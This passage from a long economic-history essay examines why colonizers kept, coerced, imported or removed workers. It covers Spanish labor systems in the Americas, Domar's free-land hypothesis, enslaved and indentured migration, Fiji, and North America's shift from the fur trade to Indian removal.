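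Disease, the other rival explanation, affects the conqueror's calculation by lowering the value of land, since a deadly climate keeps away the newcomers who would rent it. Acemoglu and colleagues argued in their 2001 article on colonial origins that Europeans settled where they could expect to survive.

The evidence for this came from death rates among early European settlers in 64 countries, and has been disputed for years. Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, objected that Acemoglu and colleagues had assigned 36 of the 64 countries rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The figures also mixed laborers, bishops and soldiers. Many of the soldiers were on campaign, when death rates are usually higher than in barracks, and Albouy argued that the groups had been combined in ways that favored the hypothesis. Once he allowed for such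 problems, the link between settler deaths and secure property rights was no longer reliable.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* that Albouy's approach would discard all the Latin American data and much of the African data, almost 60 percent of the sample. They considered this unwarranted because specific information exists about European deaths in those places. In an earlier version of the reply, Acemoglu and colleagues (2011) reported that limiting the influence of the highest death rates did not change their results.

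Albouy's serious criticism of the borrowed figures shows that they are weak evidence of how important disease was, but it does not show that disease was unimportant. Both sides were also arguing about whether settler deaths can explain property rights and incomes today, which is a different question from why colonizers kept or removed people.

Arias and Girod's data allow a more direct check. Settler mortality was about equally high in Mexico and Argentina, yet in 2011 they found early free labor in 43 percent of Argentina's territories and none of Mexico's. Disease cannot explain that difference, but the two countries had very different native governments. (The contrast may be less stark than it looks, since the 2012 version records some free labor in parts of Mexico.)

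Adding settler mortality to the analysis of how quickly colonists settled hardly changed the effect of native hierarchy. Colonial governors arrived sooner in deadlier countries when measured with the death rates that Acemoglu and colleagues used, but there was no clear relationship with Albouy's revised rates. These results make sense if a governor and a few officials were enough to collect tribute or run a mine, because a deadly climate could keep out thousands of farming families without keeping out such a small group.

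So disease probably helps to explain why some colonies never attracted enough settlers to displace anyone, and native hierarchy helps to explain where colonists forced local people to work. It is harder to tell from these comparisons whether a need for labor ever restrained colonizers who had the numbers and power to remove people. Climate and native institutions usually changed slowly, but the demand for workers could collapse within a generation, so studying a single colony before and after such a change can be more revealing than comparing hundreds of territories.

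## How did Spain live off the labor of Mexico and Peru?

Before Spain reached Mexico and Peru, it tried to live off native labor in the Caribbean, but the workers died out. On Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, the Taíno fished and farmed on a small scale. Spanish settlers found gold in the streams in the 1490s, and Christopher Columbus assigned them Taíno communities to pan for it. In 1503 Queen Isabel put this practice under royal control as the encomienda.

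Seed (2001) explains in *American Pentimento* that an encomendero, a colonist who held an encomienda, could make a community work but did not own anyone in it. In return, he had to protect the people and teach them Christianity, which on Hispaniola mostly meant making sure they went to Mass. Native chiefs had to choose who would work.

Historians' estimates of the Taíno population in 1492 range from 60,000 to 8 million. Livi Bacci (2003), in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe*, considers 200,000 to 300,000 most likely, based partly on how much food the island could produce and how many chiefs it had. Spaniards recorded 60,000 people in 1508, under 34,000 in 1510 and about 26,000 in 1514. A smallpox epidemic in 1518–19 left only a few thousand. By mid-century the Taíno communities no longer existed, although some people of mixed descent survived.

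The explanation for the Taíno's decline depends partly on how many there were to begin with. If millions died within thirty years, it is hard to see what besides disease could have killed them. If Livi Bacci's estimate is right, the population had fallen by about nine-tenths before the first recorded epidemic. Earlier epidemics may have gone unrecorded, but priests, officials and settlers wrote a lot about why the Taíno were dying, and they mainly blamed the search for gold and the encomienda.

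About a third of able-bodied Taíno men worked in the mines, some for up to ten months a year. Other Taíno had to grow food for them and the Spaniards. Encomenderos moved communities around the island and split up families, and many Spaniards took Taíno women as concubines. In 1514 children under 14 made up only a tenth of the population, far too few to replace the adults who died.

### Why settlers destroyed workers they needed

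When miners died, the crown lost revenue and the colony lost labor. But an individual settler could gain by overworking people, because at first the governor could reassign a community to someone else after two or three years.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker produces 10 units a year and lives for 18 years if treated tolerably, but produces 25 a year and dies after three years if overworked. A settler with a two-year grant gets 50 units by overworking him and only 20 by treating him tolerably. A settler with a permanent grant would have a reason to keep him alive, because he would produce 180 units over 18 years, compared with 75 if overworked.

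But that reason disappears if replacements are cheap enough. Six workers in succession would yield 450 over the same 18 years, so even a permanent holder would do better by working each one to death if each of the five replacements cost less than 54. Spaniards did bring captives from other islands and the mainland to Hispaniola, as well as enslaved Africans.

When the settlers asked for permanent grants, they themselves blamed the overwork on short ones. They stood to gain from this argument, but a royal commission of friars agreed with it, and by 1517 the grants had become permanent in practice. Smallpox arrived a year later, so we can't tell whether longer grants would have saved anyone.

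A colony can depend on its workers even when each person who controls them gains by working them to death. When the island's population collapsed, no single settler bore the whole loss. In 1514 officials divided the remaining 26,000 people among 498 encomenderos, and many settlers left after the conquest of Mexico.

### The encomienda on the mainland

Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs in 1521 and gave his followers encomiendas, although the crown tried to forbid it. An encomienda entitled its holder to a community's labor and to goods, such as blankets and food, that he could sell. The community also housed and fed its own workers, so the holder didn't have to pay for their upkeep.

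Like Arias and Girod, Newson (1993) argues in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650* that Spain could adapt the tribute and labor systems of the Aztec and Inca empires. She adds that native lords helped control the workers.

Seed thinks Spanish officials exaggerated how closely their tax followed Aztec tribute. Spain taxed each man of fighting age, as Muslim rulers in medieval Spain had taxed Christians and Jews. The Aztecs had demanded goods from whole towns, and not every commoner had to contribute. Both accounts can be true if Spain kept the native tax collectors but changed the tax.

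Farming communities that paid tribute could keep their land. Settlers needed official approval to buy it, and royal courts usually sympathized with communities that sued over encroachments. But the tribute was so heavy that many people left to look for paid work, and officials could jail or whip native leaders whose communities paid too little.

The size of the mainland population also made Spanish demands easier to bear. Livi Bacci illustrates this with a rough calculation for Hispaniola in 1502. It assumes 3,000 Spaniards who each consumed three times as much as a Taíno, and 150,000 Taíno who grew only what they needed. Supporting the Spaniards would have taken about 13 percent of what the rest of the population lived on. Sending 12,000 men to the mines and assigning 12,000 more to feed them would have raised the share to 36 percent.

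In 1570, Mexico had about 20,000 Europeans and 3.3 million Indigenous people. Even if Mexican farmers had produced no surplus, supporting the Europeans would have taken less than 4 percent of what everyone else lived on, and the farmers did produce a surplus. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and some districts suffered far more than the average, but they may help explain why similar demands could starve one society and not another.

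### Labor drafts and the mita

The crown did not want a class of powerful lords in America. When it tried to abolish the encomienda in the New Laws of 1542, civil war broke out in Peru, so the crown weakened it gradually by limiting inheritance and pressing encomenderos to take goods or money instead of labor. Newly arrived settlers without encomiendas wanted workers too, and epidemics had left fewer workers.

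In Mexico the crown increasingly relied on a labor draft called the repartimiento. Communities owed a quota of workers for a limited time. Native leaders still had to find the workers, royal officials assigned them to employers, and the employers owed them wages. Drafts could serve public projects as well as private employers, and in 1607 some 15,000 Indigenous people spent eleven months digging a drainage tunnel to protect Mexico City from floods.

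Peru's mita, which ran from 1573 to 1812, took its name from an Inca system in which married men took turns working for the state, mostly in farming and construction. The Incas had also fed communities during famines. Viceroy Toledo kept the rotation but used it to send workers to the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Refiners needed the mercury to extract silver from ore.

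*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) gives quotas of 14,181 men for Potosí and 3,280 for Huancavelica. Officials chose communities mainly for their closeness to the mines and their altitude, because they thought only highland people could survive hard labor at over 4,000 meters. These communities sent a seventh of their men at a time, so each man was due to serve once every seven years.

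Toledo based the quotas on his census and an inventory of the mines. According to Dell, one drawback of coercion was that it risked wiping out Peru's workforce, as mining had done in the Caribbean. The one-seventh limit, which already applied to local drafts before Toledo used it for the mines, spread the burden in a way that Hispaniola's encomenderos had not.

Native lords had to gather the drafted men, deliver them and see that they reported for work. A lord who could not fill his quota owed enough silver to hire substitutes. Carpio and Guerrero report that drafted men earned between a third and a half of the ordinary wage. The two-month journey from the province of Chucuito to Potosí involved 7,000 people, including women and children.

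Huaroto and Gallego (2023) add in *The Legacy of the Spanish Conquista in the Andes* that the pay did not cover a man's basic needs, so he brought relatives to help him survive and goods to sell. His family and village in effect subsidized the mine. Because a mine operator had each man for only one turn, he had little more reason to spare him from overwork than a settler on Hispaniola with a two-year grant had to spare his workers.

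### Population loss and recovery

Newson puts Peru's population at about 9 million before the conquest and 600,000 in 1620. Central Mexico's population fell to about 1 million from a disputed initial 10 to 25 million. She considers disease essential to any explanation but argues that colonial rule affected both how many people died and how well the population could recover. Mexico's Indigenous population began growing again in the 1620s and 1630s, while Peru's did not until the second half of the eighteenth century.

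Infections spread quickly through large, densely settled populations but could later persist there as childhood diseases. Small communities could go years without an outbreak and then lose many adults at once, which also reduced births.

Carpio and Guerrero's surname evidence indicates that the mita made population losses worse. *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (Abad and Maurer, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from records of 500 Indigenous settlements across Peru. Settlements under the encomienda or the mita lost more people than others for about a century, then recovered before independence. Surnames cannot show such a recovery, because a surname that has died out does not return when the population grows.

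Carpio and Guerrero estimate that mita districts still have over 40 percent fewer people than comparable districts outside the mita, whereas Abad and Maurer find no lasting difference.

Indigenous people also weakened the draft. Many moved away, because migrants owed no labor in their new communities. Some communities reported suspiciously high numbers of girls, who were exempt, and the people of Jauja refused to report for duty. The number of men who arrived at Potosí fell far below the official quota, even after the population had stabilized.

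### Debt labor and the hacienda

Some people escaped the draft by attaching themselves to a hacienda, a rural estate with its own resident workers. Others went into debt to local elites while serving in the mita and stayed on as wage workers. Under debt labor, a worker had to work off an employer's advance of money or goods. Native lords mattered less in this system because the debt bound an individual to an employer rather than a community to a quota.

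Landowners could also expand onto fields that epidemics had emptied, and some people who had once farmed their own fields came to work for them. The labor shortage gave some workers more bargaining power, but employers continued to use coercion alongside wages and debt.

### Does the mita still make people poorer?

Dell compared districts on either side of the mita's boundary in southern Peru, along a stretch where altitude and ethnic makeup were similar. Household consumption in 2001 was about 25 percent lower inside the boundary, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher. Haciendas had developed mainly outside the boundary. Dell suggests that their owners' secure property rights and political connections helped them obtain roads and other public goods.

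Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, extended the comparison to 2019 and found a consumption gap of about 30 percent. But they found no significant income gap among households headed by people born in the 1990s, and the gap in poverty rates among the poorest households had disappeared. They credit cash transfers to poor families. Huaroto and Gallego found no difference today in public education or road density, which makes Dell's explanation of the consumption gap less convincing but does not cast doubt on the gap itself.

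Abad and Maurer question the boundary used to separate drafted from exempt communities. The borders of colonial provinces shifted, and when Abad and Maurer matched individual settlements to modern districts, they found drafted and exempt communities mixed together. They found that the mita had no long-run effect on landownership, literacy, roads or night-time light, a rough measure of economic activity. The studies that support Dell's result use much the same boundary, so they cannot resolve this objection, and the size of the mita's effect on living standards today remains uncertain.

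Huaroto and Gallego also found that people in mita districts are more likely to identify as Indigenous and speak a native language. They think the hardship of the draft made people rely more on their communities. If the mita boundary is a valid basis for comparison, two centuries of forced labor strengthened Indigenous identity, which elimination in Wolfe's sense would have dissolved.

### Spanish law or the peoples Spain met?

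Seed argues that Spain kept native people in place because its colonists valued control over labor, while English colonists valued land. Under a rule Spain had adopted from Islamic law, gold and silver belonged to the community of believers, with the king as steward. A settler could get a license to work a mine but could not own it, so he needed labor to become rich. English law allowed private ownership of mines, and English settlers could claim land by building, fencing or planting on it.

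She rejects the usual explanation that Spanish and English colonialism differed because Spain happened to find empires while England found hunters. Spain demanded labor even from the small-scale societies of the Caribbean, which it met first. In Brazil the Portuguese met peoples much like those the English met in North America, yet did not argue that native ways of hunting and farming entitled Europeans to the land.

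These cases are good evidence that legal customs shaped what colonists wanted, but the colonists' desire for Indigenous labor did not keep Indigenous people alive. The Taíno died out, and Brazil's Indigenous population also fell sharply, although Livi Bacci notes that part of it merged into the Portuguese population.

Newson's comparison within Spanish America comes closer to separating the effects of law from those of local conditions, because the same laws applied throughout and officials moved between regions every few years. Spain used the encomienda and labor drafts where it found populous states, and mostly left smaller societies to missionaries. It made little effort to govern mobile hunter-gatherers unless they blocked access to mines, as in northern Mexico, or labor was extremely scarce, as in central Chile. In those places it turned to enslavement, and fighting continued for decades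 or centuries. Much of Argentina and southern Chile was still beyond Spanish control in 1650.

Spaniards on these frontiers were still after labor, which fits Seed's account of their aims. But Spanish law cannot explain why villagers in central Mexico kept their fields and their lords while people farther north faced slave raids. English law did not always lead to displacement either, since Britain ruled India's dense population largely by taxing it. Local conditions therefore seem to explain more about who stayed in place. (Newson's populous states also had rulers who collected tribute, so her comparison cannot separate the number of people from how they governed themselves, a problem Arias and Girod faced too.)

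In the 1870s and 1880s, long after independence, Argentina's army conquered the Indigenous peoples of the Pampas and Patagonia and opened their land to ranchers. The Spanish legal tradition gave these peoples little protection once their land had become more valuable than their labor.

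## Why did colonizers import enslaved and indentured workers?

Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas, even though shipping workers across an ocean was expensive and, in most of the Americas, people already lived where colonizers wanted the work done. To explain this, we need to know why colonizers forced people to work instead of paying wages, and why they so often forced people from far away.

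### Free land and forced labor

The Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer argued in 1900 that slavery could be the basis of an economy only where land was still open to newcomers. Once all the land was claimed, people without any had to work for wages, so landowners did not need to enslave them. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, turned this into a simple model in which free land, free workers and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, though any two can.

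Suppose a family can grow 100 units a year on free land and needs 50 to live on (the numbers are invented). To hire the family, a landowner must pay at least 100, because it can earn that on its own farm. But the family would produce only 100 for him, so he would gain nothing. The result is a country of family farms, like the American North.

If the government gives all the land to a few owners, a family has to work for one of them, but the owners will compete for its labor. If the family produces 100, an owner who pays 60 and keeps 40 will lose it to a neighbor who pays 70, and the bidding will continue until the wage is close to 100. An employer can pay 50 and keep the rest only if the law stops the family from leaving.

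Landowners don't need to force people to work when there are enough people to make land scarce. Ten families on an estate might produce 800 units of output in total, with the tenth family adding only 50. The owner can then hire all ten for 50 each and keep the remaining 300 as rent.

Domar was thinking of Russia, whose government paid soldiers with grants of land. The land was worth little without people to work it, and many peasants left for better soil that conquests in the east and southeast had opened up. Russian peasants were free in 1550, but a century later they were serfs.

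Domar acknowledged that his model cannot predict whether a government will be willing to restrict workers' freedom to move. The American South fit the model with "embarrassing simplicity", but he could not fully explain why the North, which also had plenty of land, used so few slaves.

### Does scarce labor lead to coercion?

The Black Death made labor scarce across Europe after 1348. Serfdom then declined in the west but grew harsher in much of the east. Domar admitted that the hypothesis did little to explain what happened in England. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky later proposed a possible reason for the different results. In their model, scarcity makes each worker more valuable to a landlord, who then has more to gain from coercion. But it also raises what the worker could earn elsewhere, which makes coercion less productive. Western Europe had larger and freer towns where a serf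 could find other work.

In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie (2017) compared places under the same laws, which removes some of the political differences. They used a 1757 tax register to study 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. In most villages, 10 percent more land per household went with 2 to 3 percent more forced labor. The effect was about three times as large when they included work by the serfs' draft animals. Forced labor is unlikely to have determined the amount of land per household, because there were strict rules against dividing or combining farms.

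*Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) found a similar effect in Estonia, where plague struck in 1605–06, 1657 and 1710–12. The last outbreak killed an estimated 57 percent of the population, but the death toll varied greatly from place to place, apparently by chance. Landlords demanded more work from their serfs where plague had made labor scarcer. They also controlled access to the towns and returned one another's runaways, so serfs had few alternatives.

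In *The Economics of Slavery in the Eighteenth-Century Cape Colony*, Green (2013) concludes that the hypothesis only partly holds for the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa. Land was plentiful. When the Dutch East India Company arrived in 1652, perhaps 50,000 Khoisan herders and hunter-gatherers lived in an area about the size of Greece. But the company first imported enslaved people for its own use in Cape Town, and in 1677 white farmers owned only 106. Most farmers were too poor to employ many workers of any kind. They bought enslaved people in large numbers only in the eighteenth century, when wheat and wine farms began to produce a surplus.

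Together, these studies make a good case that scarce labor encourages coercion where employers have the power to coerce and profitable work for people to do, but they do not explain whom employers will coerce.

### Why native workers were hard to keep

In Domar's model, a worker's alternative to working for a landowner is to farm free land. Wolfe noted that native workers often had a better alternative because they could escape into country they knew. Disease killed many of those who stayed.

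Brazil's sugar industry depended on Indigenous workers for about its first seventy years, according to Schwartz's *A Commonwealth Within Itself* (2005). The Portuguese had earlier bartered with Indigenous people for dyewood, but barter could not supply enough labor for sugar. Many people refused to work for wages or asked for firearms, and Tupinambá men considered farming women's work. Colonists therefore enslaved people, often by "ransoming" captives from Indigenous wars.

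Smallpox and measles struck Bahia between 1559 and 1563. Metcalf (2015), in *The Entradas of Bahia of the Sixteenth Century*, cites an account of 30,000 deaths in two or three months. Survivors fled inland, and expeditions to capture more people were expensive and met armed resistance. Jesuit missionaries opposed enslavement, but they offered planters workers from their mission villages, whose wages usually went unpaid.

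Records from Engenho Sergipe, a large Brazilian sugar estate, show that Africans were 7 percent of its workforce in 1574, 37 percent in 1591 and, with their Brazilian-born descendants, all of it by 1638. In 1572 an African worker there was valued at nearly three times as much as an Indigenous worker with similar skills. Planters believed that Africans were stronger. But even if both did the same work, a buyer could justify paying almost three times as much (ignoring interest) for someone he expected to stay alive and captive almost three times as long.

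Cheap Indigenous labor helped a colony with little capital build its sugar industry, whose owners later bought other workers to replace the Indigenous ones.

Legal restrictions had less effect than disease or escape. Portugal restricted the enslavement of Indigenous people in 1570 and again in 1595 and 1609, which suggests colonists were not obeying. Metcalf finds that Indigenous slavery in Bahia grew dramatically after the first of these laws, as expeditions brought thousands of captives from the interior to the coast. Like Africans, these captives were far from home, so some of the advantage planters saw in Africans may have come from distance alone.

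At the Cape, Dutch law forbade enslaving local people, but the company also had practical reasons to obey it. It wanted Khoisan cattle and needed Khoisan interpreters and go-betweens, and people it tried to coerce could move inland. The Khoisan lost this option as settlers took over their pasture and water. By 1806 they made up about 30 percent of the labor force in two farming districts, and most farmers there used both Khoisan and enslaved workers. Settlers had found another way around Domar's problem by taking the land that made people independent.

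### The trade in Indigenous captives

Colonizers also enslaved Indigenous Americans, but often sold them far from home. According to the historian Alan Gallay, more Indigenous people left Charles Town (now Charleston, South Carolina) as slaves between 1670 and 1715 than Africans arrived there (Slate, *America's Other Original Sin*, 2016). A review of Gallay's book in the history magazine Commonplace gives the number exported as 24,000 to 51,000. Colonizers sent many of them to the Caribbean.

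Carolina's traders relied on Indigenous allies to capture people from other nations, but they also cheated, beat, and sometimes enslaved these allies. In 1715 Indigenous peoples across the region killed the English traders among them and began raiding the colony. This conflict, the Yamasee War, ruined Carolina's plantations and commerce and ended the trade in captives. The colony then turned to crops grown by enslaved Africans, who had no armed allies nearby.

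Carolina's Indigenous captives sold for about as much as Africans, while Indigenous workers at Engenho Sergipe sold for less. The comparison is rough because the two markets were more than a century apart, but it is consistent with buyers paying less for people who could easily go home.

Estimates of how many Indigenous people were enslaved across the Americas are uncertain because so much of the trade was illegal. In ICT's interview *The Other Slavery*, the historian Andrés Reséndez estimated that 2.5 to 5 million were enslaved at some time between 1492 and 1900, which he called "a very preliminary range". Another historian, Brett Rushforth, told Slate that the number was 2 to 4 million. Reséndez includes arrangements that weren't called slavery if they combined forcible removal, confinement to a workplace, violence or threats, and little or no pay. This matters because Spain banned Indigenous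 slavery in 1542, but it continued under other names, according to Pacific Standard's *Shelf Help*.

Most enslaved Indigenous people were women and children, according to the Harvard Center for International Development's *The Other Slavery*, whereas the African trade took mostly men. This suggests that colonizers were not simply looking for the strongest field workers.

### Barbados and Virginia

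Barbados was uninhabited when the English settled it in 1627, so they had no native workers. They first brought in indentured servants from Britain and Ireland, who worked for a fixed number of years to pay for their passage. After planters turned to sugar in the 1640s, they bought enslaved Africans, who soon outnumbered the Europeans.

Virginia did have a native population, but its tobacco planters also relied mainly on English servants at first. A servant who survived his term could hope to get his own land, which was Domar's problem. In the late seventeenth century, fewer servants came and slave ships arrived more often. Virginia's Black population, most of it enslaved, grew from about 3,000 in 1680 to 16,000 in 1700 and 100,000 in 1750. The colony's desperate need for workers did almost nothing to protect Virginia's Indigenous peoples, whom colonists pushed off most of their land during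 the same period.

The extra surplus rulers get from native labor, compared with imported labor, protects native people from removal. If a native household yields a labor surplus of 4 a year, and imported workers would yield 3 after the cost of bringing them, rulers lose only 1 a year by replacing the household. They gain by removing it once its land is worth more than 1 a year to someone else.

### Indentured workers after slavery

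Britain ended slavery in most of its empire in 1834, though many freed people had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. The aftermath fits Domar's reasoning well. In Trinidad and British Guiana (now Guyana), which had plenty of unused land, many people left the plantations to farm for themselves. Planters replaced them with workers from India, usually on five-year contracts with criminal penalties for leaving. Barbados had little spare land, so most freed people there had to keep working on the estates, and planters brought in almost nobody from India.

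Other colonies adopted the system too:

| Destination | Indentured workers (approximate) | Native population at the time |
|---|---|---|
| British Caribbean, 1838–1917 | 430,000 from India | Mostly destroyed centuries earlier |
| Natal, 1860–1911 | 152,000 from India | African majority, still living there but with much less land |
| Queensland, 1863–1904 | 62,000 from the Pacific Islands | Aboriginal people, whom settlers were driving off their land |
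| Fiji, 1879–1916 | 61,000 from India | Fijian majority, which kept most of its land |

Natal's sugar planters were short of labor even though Africans greatly outnumbered settlers in the colony. Many Africans still had fields and cattle and would not accept low wages for year-round plantation work, so the planters recruited workers from India.

Pacific Islanders cut sugar cane in Queensland for forty years. Recruiters tricked or kidnapped some of them, especially in the early years. In 1901 Australia's new national parliament voted to end the recruitment and deport most of the Islanders who remained. It also paid to replace them by subsidizing sugar grown by white workers.

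### Fiji

If colonized people lose protection when colonizers can replace their labor, Fijians should have been in great danger. Their chiefs ceded the islands to Britain in 1874, a measles epidemic killed perhaps a quarter of the population the next year, and planters wanted both land and labor.

Fiji's first governor, Sir Arthur Gordon, stopped settlers from buying Fijian land and made it hard for planters to recruit villagers. Fijians paid their taxes in crops, which they grew in their own villages under their own chiefs. Gordon brought in workers from India partly so that plantations would not need Fijian labor. Fijians kept more than 80 percent of the land.

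Imported labor protected Fijians because the government, not the planters, decided what happened to the land. Removing Fijians would also have gained the colony little. Few Europeans wanted to settle in Fiji, and sugar needed only a small part of the islands. Planters had bought some of that land before 1874 and could lease more. Britain had recently fought a long war over land in New Zealand, and governing Fiji through its chiefs was much cheaper than fighting them.

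Fiji is therefore evidence that colonizers do not always remove people whose labor they can replace. The sugar industry depended on workers from India and did not need Fijian labor, yet the Indian workers had less security than the Fijians. Many stayed after their contracts ended. By 1946 people of Indian descent outnumbered Indigenous Fijians, but most of the farmers among them still rented their land.

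## Why did North America pass from the fur trade to Indian removal?

For about two centuries, Europeans in much of eastern North America made money from Indigenous people who stayed on their own land and hunted. In the 1830s, the United States forced tens of thousands of people, many from the same nations, to move west of the Mississippi River. The peoples and the land were the same before and after, but several other things changed around the time the fur trade declined, so it is hard to say how much the loss of the trade mattered.

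### Furs and deerskins

European hatters wanted beaver because its wool makes strong, waterproof felt. The best pelts came from places with severe winters, mostly in what is now Canada. Indigenous people, whom the economic historians Carlos and Lewis call "the primary agents" in the fur trade, trapped the animals, prepared the skins, carried them to trading posts and bargained over the price. The Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm founded in 1670, kept its staff at posts along the coast of Hudson Bay and waited for hunters and middlemen to come. Indigenous people also supplied the posts with fish and fowl.

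Hatters even paid extra for skins that Indigenous people had worn. After a year or more of wear, the long outer hairs fell out and the wool became easier to felt. From 1713 to 1726, these "coat" pelts sold in Britain for an average of 6.6 shillings, compared with 5.5 for pelts that hunters had only dried. Then hatmakers learned to treat dried pelts with mercury and nitric acid, and from 1730 dried pelts sold for more than coat pelts in almost every year. Hatters no longer needed Indigenous people to wear the pelts first, but they still needed the hunters.

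The average price of a pelt in Britain rose from about 5 shillings in 1713–22 to more than 12 in 1746–63. Hunters received part of the increase. When French traders set up posts nearby, the company had to offer more goods for each pelt, and hunters played the two sides off against each other. Hunters also had other ways to live. Carlos and Lewis think Indigenous people in the region still did at least three-quarters of their work outside the trade, so a trader who offered too little might get nothing.

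Farther south, the main product was deerskin, which Europeans used for leather. South Carolina exported 160,000 skins in 1748, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *"I" is for Indian trade* (2021). Later in the century, Panton, Leslie & Company, a Scottish firm based in Spanish Florida, took in some 250,000 a year at its height (Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Panton, Leslie & Company* gives the firm's history). New Georgia Encyclopedia's *English Trade in Deerskins and Enslaved Indians* explains that English traders also dealt in captives, often advancing guns on credit and demanding captives in payment.

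A trader could profit from a huge area of land without owning it, as long as the people who hunted there stayed. But the profit might be less than a farmer would pay for the land.

### Allies and the middle ground

France and Britain fought several wars over North America between 1688 and 1763. *The Great Power Competition for North America* (Flynn, 2023) describes their rivalry as a contest to see which could commit fewer of its own forces. Both therefore wanted Indigenous allies, and France wanted them more because it had far fewer settlers. As allies, Indigenous nations were valuable to both empires regardless of the fur trade.

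In a 1991 book, the historian Richard White used the phrase "middle ground" for the world that the French and their Indigenous allies created around the Great Lakes. Neither side could simply give the other orders, so each tried to justify what it wanted in terms it thought the other would accept. They often built working customs on misunderstandings. The French, for example, took the role of fathers in the alliance, which obliged them to give gifts and settle quarrels.

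*Creative Misunderstandings and New Understandings* (White, 2006) lists what such a world required: "a rough balance of power", a need on each side for what the other had, and neither side being strong enough to force the other to change. A French officer named Bourgmont tried to extend the same customs to the Great Plains in the 1720s. He negotiated a peace, but France had no missions, garrisons or licensed traders there to maintain it, and it collapsed after he went home.

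White's conditions help explain why the French traded with hunters while the Spanish drafted miners. Spain needed Andean workers at least as much as France needed beaver hunters, but Spain could force the Andeans to work. Hunters around the Great Lakes had guns, room to move and a rival empire to sell to. A need for people's work may therefore keep them in place, but whether they can bargain over it depends on their power.

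### What ended the dependence

Hunters killed beaver faster than the animals could reproduce. At York Factory, the Hudson's Bay Company's largest post, deliveries averaged 34,300 beaver pelts a year in 1740–43 but only 15,500 in the 1760s. At Fort Albany they fell from about 19,000 a year early in the century to 3,600 in 1770. Carlos and Lewis estimate that the beaver population fell to about half the size needed for the largest sustainable harvest. Indigenous custom let people hunt beaver for food on another group's territory, which helped prevent starvation but also gave hunters less reason to leave animals for later.

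French competition made overharvesting worse. *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* (Carlos and Lewis 1993) compared the areas around three posts and found overharvesting in two, where the company had paid more for furs to compete with the French. The third had no French competition. The rivalry strengthened hunters' bargaining position in the short run but depleted the beaver they had to sell.

The rivals then left. France gave up Canada and its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763. That year the Ottawa leader Pontiac and his allies captured eight British forts, partly hoping to bring France back into the war, but France did not return.

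The new United States government was short of money and soldiers, and Indigenous nations could still turn to Britain or Spain for help against it. By 1790 the government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it, according to *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022). In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that he would rather send troops against white intruders than fight an expensive war for their benefit. The government's calculation changed after the War of 1812, when Britain stopped backing Indigenous resistance south of Canada. Spain gave up Florida soon after.

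The settler population of the United States grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Many families could not afford public land at auction, so they settled illegally on land the government had not yet surveyed, often close to Indigenous territory. As their numbers grew, they gained political influence, and in 1830 Congress gave many of them the first right to buy the land they occupied.

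Cotton had the greatest effect in the South. British mills created huge demand for it, and some of the best soil for growing it belonged to the Creek, Choctaw and Chickasaw nations. Planters brought enslaved Black workers, so they wanted this land without the people who lived there.

### Jefferson's debt policy

In a private letter to the governor of Indiana Territory, *To Governor William H. Harrison* (1803), President Jefferson explained how the United States could get Indigenous land without a war. Game was becoming scarce, so the government would encourage Indigenous people to take up farming and weaving, and they would then need less land. Government trading houses would sell them goods at cost, which private traders could not afford to do. Jefferson would be glad to see "good and influential individuals among them run in debt", because people who could not pay became willing to sell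 land. He expected that Indigenous people would eventually either become American citizens or move across the Mississippi.

Jefferson was in a hurry. He expected France to occupy New Orleans soon, and he thought that Indigenous nations would "immediately stiffen against cessions of lands to us" once they hoped for French protection. This is strong evidence that imperial rivalry gave them bargaining power. Jefferson was telling an official how to act and asking him to keep the letter secret, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. (France sold the whole of Louisiana to the United States two months later.)

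Two treaties from 1805 show how debts led to land sales. Chickasaw leaders at first said they had no land to sell. The American agent then brought up more than $20,000 that members of the nation owed to trading companies, and the United States paid off $20,000 of it in return for 2.25 million acres, according to Chickasaw TV's *A deal struck with the federal government in order to pay $20,000*. That is less than a cent an acre. The Choctaw also gave up land, for $50,500 and a yearly supply of goods. All but $2,500 of the cash was for debts to traders and for property that Choctaw people had damaged or taken, according to the text in Oklahoma State University's *Treaty with the Choctaw, 1805*.

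Traders had their own reasons to cooperate with American expansion. The founders of Panton, Leslie & Company had sided with Spain and urged their Indigenous customers to resist it. By 1800 those customers owed the firm more than $200,000, and newer partners pressed them to sell land to repay the debt. The firm had once depended on its customers keeping their hunting grounds, but now it could recover its money only if they sold some of that land.

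### The Indian Removal Act

Most of the political pressure for removal came from the South. Over the winter of 1826–27, three southern senators worked out a strategy in which states would use their own laws to make Indigenous people leave, as Lee and the University of Georgia historian Claudio Saunt discuss in an interview. Saunt considers this strategy essential to what followed.

In May 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which allowed the president to offer land west of the Mississippi in exchange for Indigenous land inside the states and provided money for moving people. Southern slaveholders wanted the land for cotton, while northern opponents argued that the United States should honor its treaties. The act passed the House by only five votes, according to the Publishers Weekly review of Saunt's 2020 book, *Unworthy Republic*. A few more opponents could have defeated the act,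 but southern planters would still have wanted the land.

The Cherokee had done much of what Jefferson recommended. Most were farmers. They adopted a written constitution in 1827, and the next year they began printing a newspaper in English and in their own script. Wealthier Cherokee ran plantations, and by 1835 members of the nation held about 1,600 Black people in slavery.

The Cherokees' productivity did not protect them, because it brought white Georgians almost nothing. Cherokee farmers worked for themselves and paid no taxes to Georgia, so the state's politicians had none of the tax income that makes productive people worth keeping in Esteban and colleagues' model. Planters who wanted more workers could buy enslaved people. Cherokee work may even have increased the danger of removal, since it turned forest into fields that settlers wanted. A gold discovery raised the land's value further.

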